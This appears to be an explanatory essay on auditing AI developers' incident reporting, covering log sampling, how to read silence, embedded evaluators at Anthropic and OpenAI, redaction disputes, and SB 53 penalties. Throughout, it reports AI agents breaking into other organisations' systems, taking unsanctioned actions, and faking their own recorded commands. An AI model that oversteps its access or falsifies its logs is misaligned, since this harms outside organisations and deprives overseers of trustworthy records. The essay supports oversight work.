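Auditors should record who found an incident separately from who disclosed it. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, so outsiders found it first. Outside researchers also disclosed OpenAI's unauthorized wiki edits, but the company's leaders had reportedly known about them for weeks. The wiki case is a failure to disclose, which better monitoring would not fix.

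### Serious and minor reports

In most systems small failures greatly outnumber disasters, so a register that contains only serious incidents is probably missing entries. In Canada's laboratory data, about 28 people escaped infection for every person who fell ill. That ratio does not carry over to AI, but some evidence suggests that minor misbehavior by AI agents is common too. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 2,000 similar tests would have about 160 such runs to record. The UK tests used models without their usual cyber safeguards, so a lower count in a developer's register would only be a reason to ask questions.

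A register with six serious incidents and three minor ones would suggest that staff are not recording small failures, or that managers are reclassifying them. A sudden fall in minor reports while serious ones hold steady is also a warning sign, especially after a lawsuit or a change of policy. This check requires the company's internal register, because the reports California requires cover only the most serious events.

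### Revisions

The auditor saves a dated copy of each report when it appears, then compares it with the current version after one, three, six and twelve months. Early accounts of AI incidents can greatly understate their scale. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the METR and Redwood Research inquiry found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, up from the one or two previously understood to be involved.

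OpenAI has corrected its account of the break-in several times, for example to add that agents made limited use of four accounts on outside services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such corrections do not show that public reporting failed, though silent changes would. A dated correction lets readers see what the company knew and when. An auditor should worry more about undated edits and about corrections that appear only after an outsider has published the same fact.

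Anthropic's reports on break-ins by its Claude models are a good example of a correction with an explanation. On 30 July the company described three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth, from January. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a run), and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

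### Sampling the logs

The last check looks for incidents that the developer never reported. Suppose a company closed 5,000 safety and security tickets in a year, and 50 of them describe incidents that it should have reported but did not. The omission rate is 1% of the tickets. If an auditor reads n tickets chosen at random, and p is the omission rate, then:

**chance of finding at least one omission = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

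Setting the chance to 95% and solving for n gives the number of tickets to read:

| Omission rate | Tickets for an 80% chance | Tickets for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

The number of tickets an auditor needs to read for a 95% chance of finding an unreported incident is roughly 3 divided by the omission rate. An auditor who reads 299 tickets and finds none can be fairly confident that the omission rate is below 1%, but a pool of 5,000 tickets could still contain almost 50 unreported incidents.

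Reviewers also miss some omissions. If they recognize only 80% of the omissions they read, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 373. Mixing in a few tickets with known answers is a useful way to test reviewers.

Auditors can save work by sampling where omissions are likely. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 tickets mention stolen credentials or altered logs, and these contain 40 of the 50 omissions. At that 8% rate, a random sample of 36 of these tickets gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. The auditor should still read some of the other tickets, since a company that wanted to hide an incident would avoid the obvious words.

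#### Raw activity logs

Raw activity logs are much harder to sample than tickets. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Assuming for simplicity that each of the four incidents left a single transcript, a random sample would have to cover more than half of the 481 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic instead scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. An auditor could check such a search by sampling the flagged transcripts for errors in Claude's review and the unflagged ones for incidents that the scan missed.

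Neither sample helps if some logs are missing from the pool, as some were in Anthropic's first search. The auditor should therefore get a list of every system that runs models, including those used for training and internal work, and compare the number of logged runs with an independent record, such as computing bills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development.

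Agents may also have altered their own logs. In the METR and Redwood inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had faked some of the recorded commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The faking they saw was small in scale, but an auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed the real commands. It is therefore better to compare transcripts with network logs that the agents can't access.

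### How to read silence

A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incident, or it may have had one that is not yet public. If we assume, for illustration, a 50% prior probability that a reportable incident occurred, we would expect 50 of 100 such developers to have had one.

If 30% of incidents would be public by now, 15 of the 50 incidents are known and 35 are hidden. Of the 85 silent developers, 35 had an incident, so the probability that any given one did is 41%. If 90% of incidents would be public by now, 5 are hidden among 55 silent developers, and the probability is 9%.

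In general, with a prior P and a share S of incidents that would be public by now:

**probability after silence = P(1 − S) / (P(1 − S) + 1 − P)**

| Prior | After silence, if 30% would be public | After silence, if 90% would be public |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 29% |

For AI incidents, the 30% column is probably closer to the truth. The forecasting example above assumed that 60% of incidents ever become public and that 60% of those do so by the end of the year, which gives 36%. If the other 40% never become public, then starting from the 50% prior, the probability of an incident can't fall below 29%, however many years pass without a report.

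Silence is stronger evidence of no incidents if a developer that had one would probably have had several. If there were five incidents, each with an independent 30% chance of being public, all five would stay hidden 17% of the time, and silence would lower the 50% to 14%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a company that hides one incident is likely to hide the others.

An audit can reduce the probability much further than waiting can. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of catching an unreported incident and examines all 85 silent developers. The auditor would find 28 of the 35 unreported incidents. Of the 57 developers with a clean result, 7 (12%) would have had an incident.

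### What outside evaluators can see

Few outsiders have ever had the access these checks need. Since the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let some in.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Agents' behavior around the Hugging Face break-in | Almost entirely one week of events |
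| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Restricted contact with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The company's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehavior in one very large training run | First phase covers only that run |
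| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The inner workings of models in training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

#### METR at Anthropic

METR's staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions of customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, among other things. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article that quotes the company's announcement.

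The October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report predates this access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions to the review. The internal version contained examples withheld from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Readers of the public version had less reason to doubt the monitoring, which determines how many incidents a developer can report.

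The public version was also firmer on another point. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. An auditor who can get both versions of any report should compare them line by line.

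METR's first large study under closer access examined the pace of research, not incidents. It took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to it and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

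#### The inquiry of August 2026

OpenAI set the period for the METR and Redwood inquiry at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

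An auditor can learn a lot from the inquiry about what the agents did, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI reported it on time. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, the agents' earlier activity in training, or their takeover of an internal service. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

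OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. That may have made the report more accurate, but it does not replace an auditor who chooses which questions to investigate.

#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The four assessors that OpenAI named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have less access than that. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable.

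None of the four assignments is to check when OpenAI reports incidents, though two could uncover unreported ones. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an approach in which the developer makes specific claims and Apollo tries to verify or disprove them. This approach would suit incident reports well. For example, a developer could claim that it had disclosed every case of unauthorized internet access since January, and an assessor could test that claim with the sampling described above.

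Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which could hide the cases that matter. The model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was an internal-only research prototype. If Transluce found similar behavior in another such model, its full findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would see none of them. The lack of published findings from Transluce about internal models is therefore no evidence that they behave well.

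### The dispute over redactions and access

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's November study removed information that could speed up other developers.

A committee of the UK Parliament has challenged this, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the unredacted study in late November. The company refused on 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). It accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that it continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day (Byrne, 2026, under the same title) that the company's reasons for not publishing the study did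 not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, and that risk has to be weighed against Parliament's inability to judge the evidence. Anthropic's reason is also weaker for incidents than for research speed, because the date of an alert or the number of affected organizations would rarely help a rival train a better model. An agreement with evaluators could therefore exempt dates and counts from redaction.

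OpenAI has cited intellectual property too. It let Wijk and colleagues quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report contained over a hundred. The company told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of its staff described the evaluators' access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools.

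Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access may be the most serious gap for checking discovery dates, because those messages can show when staff first discussed a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary program but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge.

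Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have. The criticism of METR's authority is sound, but its presence has still been useful, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for METR.

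### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees may know about an unreported incident long before an auditor could find it. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 may not protect an engineer who reports something like the Hugging Face break-in, which state officials judged to be below the reporting threshold, but other employment laws might.

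Embedded assessors could also help check incident reports, but OpenAI's rules make this awkward. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which at least tells readers where to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

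Other industries offer little evidence on whether whistleblower channels work. A lawsuit exposed GM's ignition switch defect, a records request exposed the Texas A&M infection, and another laboratory exposed the CDC's contaminated flu sample. These cases can't show that channels fail, because problems that are fixed early after an employee complains seldom become famous. The prompt reports from Canadian laboratories are somewhat better, though still weak, evidence for protecting people who report their own mistakes. An auditor can at least count how many reports a channel received and how many led to a disclosure. If a large developer's channel has received none in a year, staff probably don't trust it or don't know about it.

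The evidence on whether penalties make reports more timely is mixed. Breach reports were often late in the UK, where lateness alone drew no fines. But US device makers also filed many late reports despite possible penalties, and GM delayed its recall under a rule that capped fines at $35 million.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is small by comparison, and its deterrent effect depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If regulators would discover one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Audits that raised the chance to one in two would have the same effect as a fivefold increase in the fine. Heavier fines for lateness could also tempt companies to move their discovery dates, as Lin and She's results suggest some already do, so regulators who raise fines should also check the dates against the tickets.

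The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by releasing models without the risk ratings that OpenAI's framework promises, including a rating for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is "confident" that it complies. The watchdog could compare the releases with the framework because the framework and the model documentation are public. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so nobody outside the state government can check them the same way.
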